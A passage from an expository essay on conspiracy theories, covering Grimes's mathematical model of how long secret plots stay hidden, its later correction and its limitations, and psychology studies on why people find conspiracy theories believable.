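$$L = 1 - e^{-\phi t}, \qquad \phi = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

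Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, the Tuskegee study that left men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. The lowest estimate, about 4 in a million, came from the surveillance programme, which Grimes assumed all 30,000 of the agency's staff had kept secret for six years.

The model also gives the probability that nobody talks. An innocent explanation predicts no exposure, so a conspiracy loses φt/ln 2 bits of likelihood relative to it over t years of silence. The last column gives this loss for 50 years.

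| Alleged conspiracy | People who would have to know | Years until exposure is 95 percent likely | Bits lost over 50 years of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine dangers hidden by two health agencies | 22,000 | 34.8 | 6 |
| Climate change invented by climate scientists | 29,083 | 26.8 | 8 |
| Faked Moon landings | 411,000 | 3.7 | 59 |
| A suppressed cure for cancer | 714,000 | 3.2 | 68 |

The risk of exposure barely lowers the probability of a small plot. Grimes calculates that 125 people could keep a secret for a century with at most a 5 percent chance of exposure, and the chance would be lower still for a lone assistant in a monastery garden.

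The original paper contained a mathematical error. For plots whose members gradually die, the formula made the probability that the plot had already failed fall over time, which is impossible. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one reader called this a basic flaw and repeated another critic's question about whether anything substantial would survive its removal. In *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced φt with a running total of φ over the years, and he later used the corrected form in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The figures in the table assume a constant number of conspirators, so the error doesn't affect them.

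Grimes could estimate p only from secrets that somebody had exposed. He acknowledges that this may make p too high, although he thinks his generous staff counts more than compensate. The highest of his three estimates of p is also 60 times the lowest. If 1,000 people keep a secret for 50 years, the plot loses about 0.3 bits with the lowest value and about 16 with the highest. And because φ is a probability and can't exceed 1, the model never makes exposure 95 percent likely in less than about three years, even with a billion conspirators.

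The head counts matter most. Deutsch's dupes can't reveal the secret because they don't know it. If only 500 people at NASA had known that the Moon landings were fake, 50 years of silence would lower the likelihood by a fraction of a bit at Grimes's preferred value of p. Grimes answers that everybody who works with scientific data would notice a fraud in it. This is plausible for climate research, where thousands of people analyse the same measurements, but much less plausible for the whole staff of a drug company.

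### What people find believable

Whether people actually prefer simple explanations is a separate question. Marsh, Coachys and Kleinberg (2022), in *The Compelling Complexity of Conspiracy Theories*, asked 192 people about ten subjects, including the death of Princess Diana and the Bermuda Triangle. Each person read a conspiracy theory about five of them and a factual explanation of the other five, and rated the complexity and believability of each from 0 to 100. The conspiracy theories averaged 45.7 for complexity, against 41.1 for the factual explanations, and 36.0 for believability, against 70.3.

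People who rated the conspiracy theories as more complex tended to find them more believable, with a correlation of 0.454. For the factual explanations, the correlation was slightly negative and not statistically significant.

The published conspiracy theories might have seemed more complex only because they had more parts, so Marsh and colleagues wrote 12 new pairs with equal numbers of parts and showed them to 200 other people. In one pair, either the Soviet or the American government paid for the cartoon *The Jetsons*. The conspiracy theories still seemed more complex (40.5 against 33.3), and complexity still correlated with believability (0.352). The researchers suggest that secrecy makes people imagine further hidden events, much as Deutsch says they should.

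These correlations compare people's average ratings, so they don't show that adding details to a theory makes it more convincing. People who already take conspiracy theories seriously may see more complexity in them. The participants also judged complexity in different ways, such as by the number of parts or the difficulty of the language, and neither is the same as the length of a program. The experiments suggest that people don't reliably treat complexity as a reason for doubt, but they don't suggest that people would be right to ignore it.

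Belief in one conspiracy theory often goes with belief in others, even incompatible ones. Poth and Dolega discuss a study by Wood and colleagues, who found that people who thought officials were hiding something were more likely to agree that Osama bin Laden was already dead when American forces reached his compound, and also more likely to agree that he was still alive. A general distrust of officials can make each story more probable. The assumption that officials deceive people needs to be described only once, so each further plot by the same officials takes fewer bits to describe. But the two stories can't both be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

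Another possible explanation is that believers give random processes too low a prior probability and so see plans behind patternless events. *Nothing Happens by Accident, or Does It?* reports three studies that found no association between such a prior and belief in conspiracy theories, even when the alternative to chance was deliberate human malice. Believers and nonbelievers judged randomness equally well, and both groups were accurate by the standard of algorithmic information theory. Their disagreement about conspiracies must therefore come from something else, such as how much they trust officials.
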